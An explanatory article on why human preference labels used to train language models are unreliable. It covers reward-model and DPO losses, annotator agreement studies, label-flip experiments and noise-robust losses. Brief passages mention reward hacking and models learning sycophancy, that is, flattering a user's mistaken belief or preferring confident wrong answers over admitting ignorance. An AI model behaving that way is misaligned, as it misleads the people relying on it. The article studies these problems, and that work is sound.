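# Unreliable human preference labels in the training of language models

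## What is preference feedback, and why was it called unreliable?

Preference feedback is a record of people's choices between answers that a language model has written. Developers use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant. A raw model has been trained on a large body of text and continues whatever text it receives. Nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "polite" that a computer could optimise directly, but people can compare two replies and pick the better one. Most people find this much easier than writing a good reply themselves, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives that ease as a core reason the approach works so well.

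Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer an annotator chose. Annotators are mostly paid contractors or crowdworkers. The dataset records the answer they pick as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", regardless of quality. If both answers are wrong, the label only marks the less bad one.

Much of the public research on such labels uses Anthropic-HH, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues described and partly released in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness half of the data, they asked for help with tasks and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more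 harmful reply, which counts as the rejected one in training. Anthropic did not define helpfulness or harmlessness, and let the workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

Some information about preferences is lost before training starts. Anthropic's interface had an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that the training kept only the direction of the preference, so a nearly arbitrary choice and an obvious one got the same label. Meta's Llama 2 team added the strength of the preference to the training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

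### How training uses the labels

To learn from the pairs, developers need a rule that connects choices to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score and says that

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

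The classic way to use this rule is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT in three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 further prompts. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices.
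3. The language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores go up.

In the second step, the reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the labels:

L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all preference pairs

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer (the winner), y_l is the rejected one (the loser), r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer scores 3 points above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is about 0.05. If it scores 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05, and training strongly adjusts the reward model to reverse the order.

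The third step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_θ is the language model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, and π_ref is the copy saved after the first step. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π_θ writes to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the trained model have moved from those of the saved copy, and β sets the price of moving. Without that second term the language model would drift towards strange answers on which the reward model's scores mean little.

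Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward r, the language model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). One can solve this for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

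where π is that best possible language model and π(y | x) the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

E is now the average over preference pairs, and the other symbols mean what they did before. Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the saved copy. The step is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order from the label.

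Neither loss has a term for who gave the label. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that a single hidden reward function generates all the preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as one of the method's presumptions: that one model can represent many users' preferences by aggregating them.

Bradley-Terry allows for chance, since the lower-scoring answer wins some of the time. But suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 60 choose A. The best-fitting score gap is log(60/40), about 0.41, and the reward model learns this gap whatever caused the split. The cause may be mistakes, if A is better by everyone's standards and 40 people misread the question. It may be unstable judgment, if all 100 are nearly indifferent and would choose differently tomorrow. Or it could be a real difference between people, if 60 want short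 answers, 40 want long ones, and everyone is sure of their choice.

Bai and colleagues trained some preference models mainly on helpfulness labels and others mainly on harmlessness labels, both from Anthropic's own data, and tested each on the other kind. The models did much worse than chance. An answer preferred by one standard tends to be rejected by the other, so a label means little unless we know which standard the labeler used. Models trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to handle both.

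Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Lambert's account, preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. There is no answer key for checking labels of these qualities.

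### The position paper and its 160 pairs

Human preference labels are the subject of *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a position paper by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. It appeared at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper divides research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and goals, into two kinds. Algorithm-centred work covers the design of reward models and training methods, reward hacking (a model earning high scores without doing what people wanted), robustness and ways to combine diverse preferences. Data-centred work examines whether the feedback is accurate, unbiased and representative, and whether anyone can collect enough of it. Yeh, Wang and colleagues think the field has neglected data-centred work, and that good algorithms will still fail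 on flawed data. They also discuss preferences that change over time or with context, and the weaknesses of feedback from AI systems.

The standard losses above cannot distinguish a careless label from a considered one, but the paper goes a bit too far in stating that algorithm-centred work assumes its data to be perfect. Bradley-Terry allows for mistakes on close calls, and the paper itself cites a version of DPO built for noisy labels.

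Their evidence is a small study in which three members of the lab relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, 80 from the helpfulness half and 80 from the harmlessness half. Unlike the original crowdworkers, they could choose from four answers: the chosen reply is better, the rejected reply is better, both are good, or both are bad. The result was "rejected is better" for 25% of the pairs and "both are bad" for another 25%.

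The three did not always agree among themselves either. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators that corrects for luck, was 0.46. The formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement (how often two annotators, taken at random, gave a pair the same answer) and P_e is the agreement to expect if they had answered at random, each answer coming up as often as it did overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck would produce. If the annotators had used the four answers equally often, luck alone would give 25% agreement, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two annotators matched on about 60% of pairs. Researchers usually call that moderate. It is a shaky standard for declaring other people's labels wrong, though the four-way question was also harder than the one the crowdworkers faced.

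### Six sources of unreliability

Yeh and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind the bad or disputed labels and sorted them into six.

The first is plain mislabelling. In their main example, a user who has been discussing date ideas with the model likes its suggestion of board games and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen reply says the model is an expert on board games and offers to design a customised one. The rejected reply suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike or cooking together. The lab preferred the rejected reply, and most readers probably would too. There is some doubt, because "others" could mean other board games or other activities. The authors concede this but argue that the chosen reply recommended neither.

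Three further sources concern taste and standards. Some questions are subjective and lack the context needed to settle them. For example, when a visitor to San Diego asks for more ideas, one reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer, but nobody knows what the visitor enjoys. Annotators may also apply different criteria, such as when one reply answers directly and the other asks a follow-up question first. Or they may share criteria but differ in how strictly they apply them. When two replies give weak tips for meeting new people, one annotator calls both bad, while another prefers the first for its wording.

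With the last two sources, neither reply is good. Both may contain harmful advice, such as workable ways to kill birds or cheat on an exam, or both may be false or irrelevant, like replies that drift into talk about TV shows. The crowdworker had no "both are bad" button and so had to pick one, perhaps at random or because of some trivial detail. The loss then raises one bad answer's score above the other's, but doesn't push both scores low. Anthropic's design probably made such pairs common. Bai and colleagues explain that conversations in the harmlessness half go "down" in desirability because workers keep choosing the worse reply, which the researchers wanted so that they could explore bad behaviour thoroughly.

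The paper gives each source's share in two subsets of the 160 pairs, those on which the three lab members had low agreement and those on which they agreed that both replies were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Low agreement | Both replies bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 6% at most | 0% |
| Subjective question, missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
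| Harmful suggestions in both | 6% at most | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 6% at most | 36% |

In the low-agreement column, the three sources marked "6% at most" together account for 6%. The disagreement inside the lab therefore came almost entirely from taste, criteria and thresholds rather than error, and more careful annotation would not remove those differences. The sample is small. A quarter of the 160 pairs is 40, so 39% in the right-hand column represents about 15 pairs.

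The authors end with seven directions for research:

- collect more diverse feedback, and do not rely on size alone
- keep collecting as social norms and personal preferences change
- have people and AI systems work together on making labels reliable
- develop robust ways to clean out flawed labels
- clean out poor prompts and answers too
- put AI feedback under the oversight of trained human reviewers
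- agree on standard procedures for verifying feedback

These are broad, and the paper does not test them.

### Does the 25% hold for the whole dataset?

An earlier version of the paper helps explain the headline figure. Yeh and colleagues put it online in October 2024 under a different title, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, as an empirical study that ended with a method for cleaning the dataset. They first ran eight reward models from the top of RewardBench, a public ranking of such models, on Anthropic-HH. Each model scored both answers in a pair, and the higher score counted as its vote. They counted how many of the eight votes matched the human label, then drew 40 pairs from each of four groups for the lab members to relabel.

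| Committee votes that match the human label | Share of the dataset | Share of the 160 relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 25% |
| One to three | 18.66% | 25% |
| Four to seven | 37.16% | 25% |
| All eight | 37.07% | 25% |

Most of the plain errors turned up in the group with no matching votes. Mislabelling explained 64% of the cases examined in that group, and the lab members often found the rejected reply more appropriate. The ICML version omits the committee and drops that column from its table of sources.

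It also describes the sample differently, as 160 random pairs, but the number of pairs and every percentage in the two remaining columns are the same. A new random draw could reproduce all of these percentages, but the sample is far more likely to be the old one. If so, half of the relabelled pairs come from the two groups where most of the committee voted against the human label, while those groups hold only about 26% of the dataset. Wrong labels would then be over-represented in the sample, and 25% would probably overstate the error rate of Anthropic-HH as a whole.

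How much the plain average overstates the rate depends on the figures for each group. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the lab members had preferred the rejected reply in 60% of the first group, 25% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the fourth. The plain average is 25%, as in the paper, but weighting by the real size of the groups lowers it to 14.5%. All this is inferred from the two texts, and it would not hold if the 2025 sample turned out to be new. Weighting may also lower the "both are bad" figure, though probably by less, since such pairs were most common in the second group, which is only slightly over-represented.

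The committee is not fully independent of the labels either. At least one of its eight reward models was trained on Anthropic-HH, including some of the labels it was used to check, which would tend to raise its agreement with them. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may differ from true human preferences, and they hoped that using a committee would reduce the effect of any single model's biases.

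The study is also narrow. Even if its 160 pairs were a truly random sample, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. All the pairs come from one 2022 dataset, whose replies came from Anthropic's models of that time, and Yeh and colleagues call for research on whether the same problems appear elsewhere. Such research is hard to do in public because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

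The three annotators came from the authors' own lab and were reading other people's conversations. In Anthropic-HH, the person who wrote the question also chose between the replies. The annotators had to guess what "others" meant in the board-games conversation, whereas the original worker knew.

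## How often do people disagree or contradict themselves, and is that error?

Disagreements like those in the Wisconsin lab are common. In most published studies, two people who compare the same pair of answers pick the same one roughly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

### Agreement between people

In one of the older comparisons, Bai and colleagues checked their own choices against their crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs from Anthropic-HH and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor compared with similar projects. They suspected an unlucky sample, because their reward model also scored several points lower on these pairs than on the full test set. Pairs that the workers considered toss-ups can't explain the low agreement, because Anthropic had excluded every comparison in which a worker chose the weakest available preference.

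Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported a similar 62.7% agreement for 500 comparisons, but measured it differently. They compared a fourth annotator with the majority of three others and gave half credit when only the annotator or only the majority called the answers equal.

Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

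Agreement is somewhat higher in newer studies with better-qualified annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time across 5,651 pairs. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, where taste presumably matters more.

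Ordinary crowdworkers disagree a lot. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them scored 900 assistant answers. The agreement between each worker's scores and the average of the others' scores was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. Part of that figure comes from removing disagreement before measuring it. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and threw out the pair if even those lay far apart. The weighted kappa also penalises small differences in preference strength only lightly. Recruitment and training probably raised agreement too.

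### What an agreement rate implies about errors

Suppose every pair has one right label, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2 · P(agree) − 1)) / 2

With 63% agreement, the square root is about 0.51 and ε is about 24.5%. The table applies the formula to the studies above that compared individual annotators.

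| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% | 25.9% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 19.2% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts | 71.4% | 17.3% |

The 24.5% estimate is close to the 25% of labels that the Wisconsin lab would have reversed, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If Anthropic's researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. The 63% agreement could also occur without any errors, if people always agree on 26% of the pairs and are indifferent between the answers in the other 74%.

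The reason experts disagree affects how accurate a reward model can be. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. That bound would be correct if the experts had chosen at random on 57% of the pairs and agreed on the rest. But if they were making independent mistakes at a rate of 17.3%, a model that always gave the right answer would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

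### Where the "20 to 40%" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20% to 40% of the labels are wrong. The claim goes back at least to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled the range from other papers' figures and did not measure it.

Gao and colleagues list an error rate of 19–37% for human labels, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). In that study, two people judging the same chatbot answers agreed on 81% of votes without ties and 63% with ties included. They therefore disagreed on 19% and 37%, so Gao and colleagues seem to have counted every disagreement as one wrong label, as if one of the two people were always right. Under the formula above, 81% agreement implies an error rate of only 10.6%. The formula doesn't apply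 to the 63%, because when one person calls a tie and another picks A, neither has reversed the other's preference.

The same table gives AI feedback a noise rate of 15–34% on that benchmark. Those figures match GPT-4's rate of disagreement with humans there, since it agreed with them on 85% of votes excluding ties and 66% including them. So human labels count as correct in one row and as noisy in another. Gao and colleagues also describe the labelers as crowdworkers, while Zheng and colleagues recruited mostly graduate students and considered them experts.

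Other papers then repeated the range. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote that many studies had "observed" noise of 20–40%, citing seven papers, including Gao's. They count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) instead estimates noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions, so this estimate also measures disagreement, in this case between a person and a model. The true share of wrong labels could be 20–40% for some datasets, but these sources don't establish that.

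### Do people agree with themselves?

If people have settled preferences, they should give the same answer when asked again. In the ICML position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored the same or very similar material twice. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

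The 673 cases in PluriHarms need careful interpretation because they come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of those pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The PRISM figures don't fit together well. The gap averaged 23.7 points over all 683 pairs. If four fifths of the gaps were below 15, the remaining fifth would have to average more than 58 points, but the exact repeats among them averaged only 35.

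Those exact repeats are 44 cases in which someone scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, but the person answers anyway | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
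| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that has not settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research, where Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked about the same political issues months apart. The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that the researchers picked because they were inconsistent. They left out consistent repeats, so the figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all preference labels. They also used the content to decide each case's category, so their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

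When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. But this doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, which may partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

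These findings concern ratings, but most preference training uses choices between answers. If one answer's score drifts from 87 to 54 and the other answer gets 30 both times, the choice stays the same. Choices may also be steadier than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had annotators judge aesthetic quality both by rating and by comparing pairs, and their rankings matched the group's better when they compared pairs. When rating, some annotators gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time and others 81%.

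Bansal and colleagues found that human ratings of answers conflicted with direct comparisons in 58% of cases, although that figure includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. The conflicts tended to involve answers that people saw as close in quality.

In a small study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

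| First judgment | Same reply preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each person had a fixed favourite and sometimes chose the other answer at random, 68% self-agreement would mean they did so in 20% of judgments. That estimate is probably too high, since the other 32% can include changes to "about the same" as well as changes to the opposite answer. The difference between slight and strong preferences makes sense, but with so few cases it could be chance. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had context that most annotators lack. If self-agreement is generally this low, unstable judgment alone could produce much of the disagreement between people, but ten participants are too few to conclude that.

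### Choices that people don't remember

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold to a choice they have just made. The experiment adapts studies of choice blindness, in which psychologists secretly swapped the photo of a face someone had just picked, and most people didn't notice. Fifty people on the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic-HH. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice.

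Nobody objected in 91% of the 200 swaps. For example, one person had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" goes back to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is based on a strict criterion, since a swap counted as detected only if the person explicitly said that this was not their choice. Some justifications still described the reply the person had originally picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at least once. Others may have noticed but not wanted to argue with the website.

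The result shows weak memory of the choice or weak commitment to it, not that the first choice was wrong. A person can compare two replies carefully, choose the better one and forget which it was a minute later. Wu argues that people who fail to object leave a corrupted training signal, but a normal annotation project stores the first click and doesn't swap anything. The experiment's more direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the existing Anthropic-HH labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

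### When disagreement is not error

Suppose 25% of all possible labels for a pair favour answer B. As with the 60–40 split described earlier, some labels may be mistakes, a minority of people may really prefer B, or everyone may find the choice close, with the same reward gap of log 3 (about 1.1). If the dataset has one label per pair, it contains only an "A" or a "B" in each case, so we can't tell the cause from that label.

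If 75 out of 100 people choose response A and 25 choose B, the split could come from a minority who really prefer B, from random mistakes, or from a close call. Asking the same people twice helps separate these explanations. People who really prefer B will choose it again almost every time. If the cause is random mistakes or a close call, people will repeat their first answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). To tell mistakes from close calls, researchers can ask how strong the preference is or give people more time, which should reduce mistakes but not make a close call any clearer.

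Several studies suggest that much of the disagreement between labelers has causes other than error. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied datasets with several labels per pair and found diverging preferences in more than 30% of the examples. They traced the disagreements to vague prompts, differences in style, refusals and annotation errors, with causes such as vagueness and style accounting for most of them. The Wisconsin lab similarly found that its own disagreements came mostly from taste and standards. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generation, also separates mistakes from subjective minority preferences.

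In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which standard they apply. They show that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on each answer's average win rate against all the alternatives. This follows from the loss because, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores must reproduce each answer's average win rate, so a higher average means a higher score.

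Borda count takes no account of how much people care. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of benefit, 40% prefer B by 4 units, and everyone always picks their favourite. The labels favour A by 60 to 40. The average benefit of choosing A over B, however, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1

so B would do more good overall. No label in this example is wrong, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

Less reliable labels would lead the reward model to the correct ranking. If each person chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with probabilities set by how strongly they preferred A or B, the first group would pick A 73% of the time and the second would pick B 98% of the time. A's total share would fall to about 45%, so the reward model would rank B higher. People choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, so some of the apparent noise carries information about how strong those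 preferences are.

A third answer can change the result too. Say 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model will then score B above A, even though most people prefer A to B.

### Errors that people share

Adding annotators helps when their mistakes are independent. If each annotator is wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 15.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong only 4.9% of the time. But annotators can also share the same mistake, and then adding more of them makes the result worse. If 60% of annotators prefer a certain kind of bad answer, a majority vote of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine picks it 73% of the time.

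One such bias is a preference for answers that look well supported. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have detected with a single click. Workers may also favor confident answers. Anthropic's reward models, trained on these workers' choices, scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing. However, the researchers had written the wrong answer, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data.

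In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

The evidence on whether people prefer longer answers is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no real difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped all answers at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). In Wu's experiments, a reward model trained on unaltered Anthropic-HH labels gave slightly higher scores to longer replies, with a correlation of 0.16. That could be a bias, or longer replies may often be more useful.

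Agreement rates can't reveal a shared bias, and the bias may even raise them. The equation for 63% agreement has a second solution, an error rate of ε = 75.5%, because two people who are each wrong 75.5% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 75.5% of the time.

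## What do wrong labels do to training, and can the loss function correct for them?

Random label errors make a reward model less confident well before they do much harm to its accuracy. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

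The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, changed little. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%. These flips were in addition to any errors already in the dataset.

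Gao, Alon and Metzler had already reported in 2024 that alignment performance falls as the noise rate rises. Wu's experiment showed that the usual accuracy check can miss much of the damage.

The reason is in the loss. Suppose that without flips a share η of labels would favour answer A, and that each label then flips with probability ε. The share that favours A becomes

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

Suppose a correct label would favor response A over response B with probability η, and each label is flipped with probability ε, so that the recorded label favors A with probability q. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the flips move the best-fitting reward gap under DPO from log(η / (1 − η)) to log(q / (1 − q)). The same holds for a reward model. If η is 90% and ε is 20%, q is 74% and the gap shrinks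 from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still has the higher reward. With unlimited data, random flips at a rate below 50% would shrink every gap and reverse none of them. Accuracy would not show this shrinkage, because it depends only on which response has the higher reward.

If wrong labels only shrank the rewards, developers could compensate by lowering β, since halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling β in the RLHF objective. But real datasets are finite, and wrong labels also change how the model ranks responses. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

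Wu also tested how well reward models select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels graded that answer. Selection by a model trained on unflipped labels raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

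Even for the reward model trained on 50% flips, the top score rose as the number of answers grew. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight, whatever the scores mean, so a developer watching only these scores would see what looked like steady progress. That model's scores also tended to rise with the length of the answer (rank correlation 0.39), so they weren't purely random.

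It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising because a reversed clear pair produces a larger loss. Wu argues that close pairs drive a disproportionate part of what a reward model learns. However, the test is harsher than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed all of the close pairs and an annotator who can't decide would get only about half of them wrong.

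### Two corrections for random flips

If developers know the noise rate ε, they can build it into the loss. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(l, w) the loss on the same pair with the label reversed.

The simpler correction is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO:

L_smooth = (1 − ε) · L(w, l) + ε · L(l, w)

With ε = 0.2, this loss is lowest for a single label when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. Training then stops widening the gap. This prevents overconfidence in any one label, but it doesn't undo the average effect of the flips.

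Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why, let L be the loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the dataset has the correct label, and with probability ε it has the wrong one. The expected value of the robust loss is therefore

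{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two L′ terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, the result is L. On average, then, training on flipped labels with this loss is the same as training on correct labels with the ordinary loss.

For a pair with many labels, the table shows the probability of A winning that a model would learn under each loss if both corrections assume ε = 0.2.

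| Loss | 60% of labels favour A | 80% of labels favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Robust DPO | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Suppose 80% of labels prefer A to B, and ε, the assumed rate of wrong labels, is 0.2. Plain DPO uses the 80% as its target. Label smoothing changes the target to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is further from certainty, and robust DPO changes it to (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.00. The robust DPO target is correct if everyone prefers A and all the labels for B are accidents. But if 20% of people really prefer B, the plain DPO target is correct and robust DPO discards the minority's preference. The labels are the same in both cases, so choosing ε partly means deciding whose disagreement counts as error.

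A moderate error in ε also changes the result. If the true noise rate were 10%, the correct figure would be 87.5%, not 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known in their theory, but suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

Robust DPO has a further weakness when each pair has only one label, as most do. As the model becomes more certain of that label, L(l, w) grows without limit, so the robust loss keeps falling without reaching a minimum. With ε = 0.2, the push towards the recorded label is always at least a third of the strongest push plain DPO can give. The method relies on conflicting labels for similar pairs to counter this push.

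Noise also makes data less useful, even with the right correction. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

√(d / n) / (1 − 2ε)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep the same guarantee as with clean labels, developers would need about 2.8 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The proof covers a simplified class of language models. In experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic-HH with artificially flipped labels, robust DPO did better than both plain DPO and smoothing.

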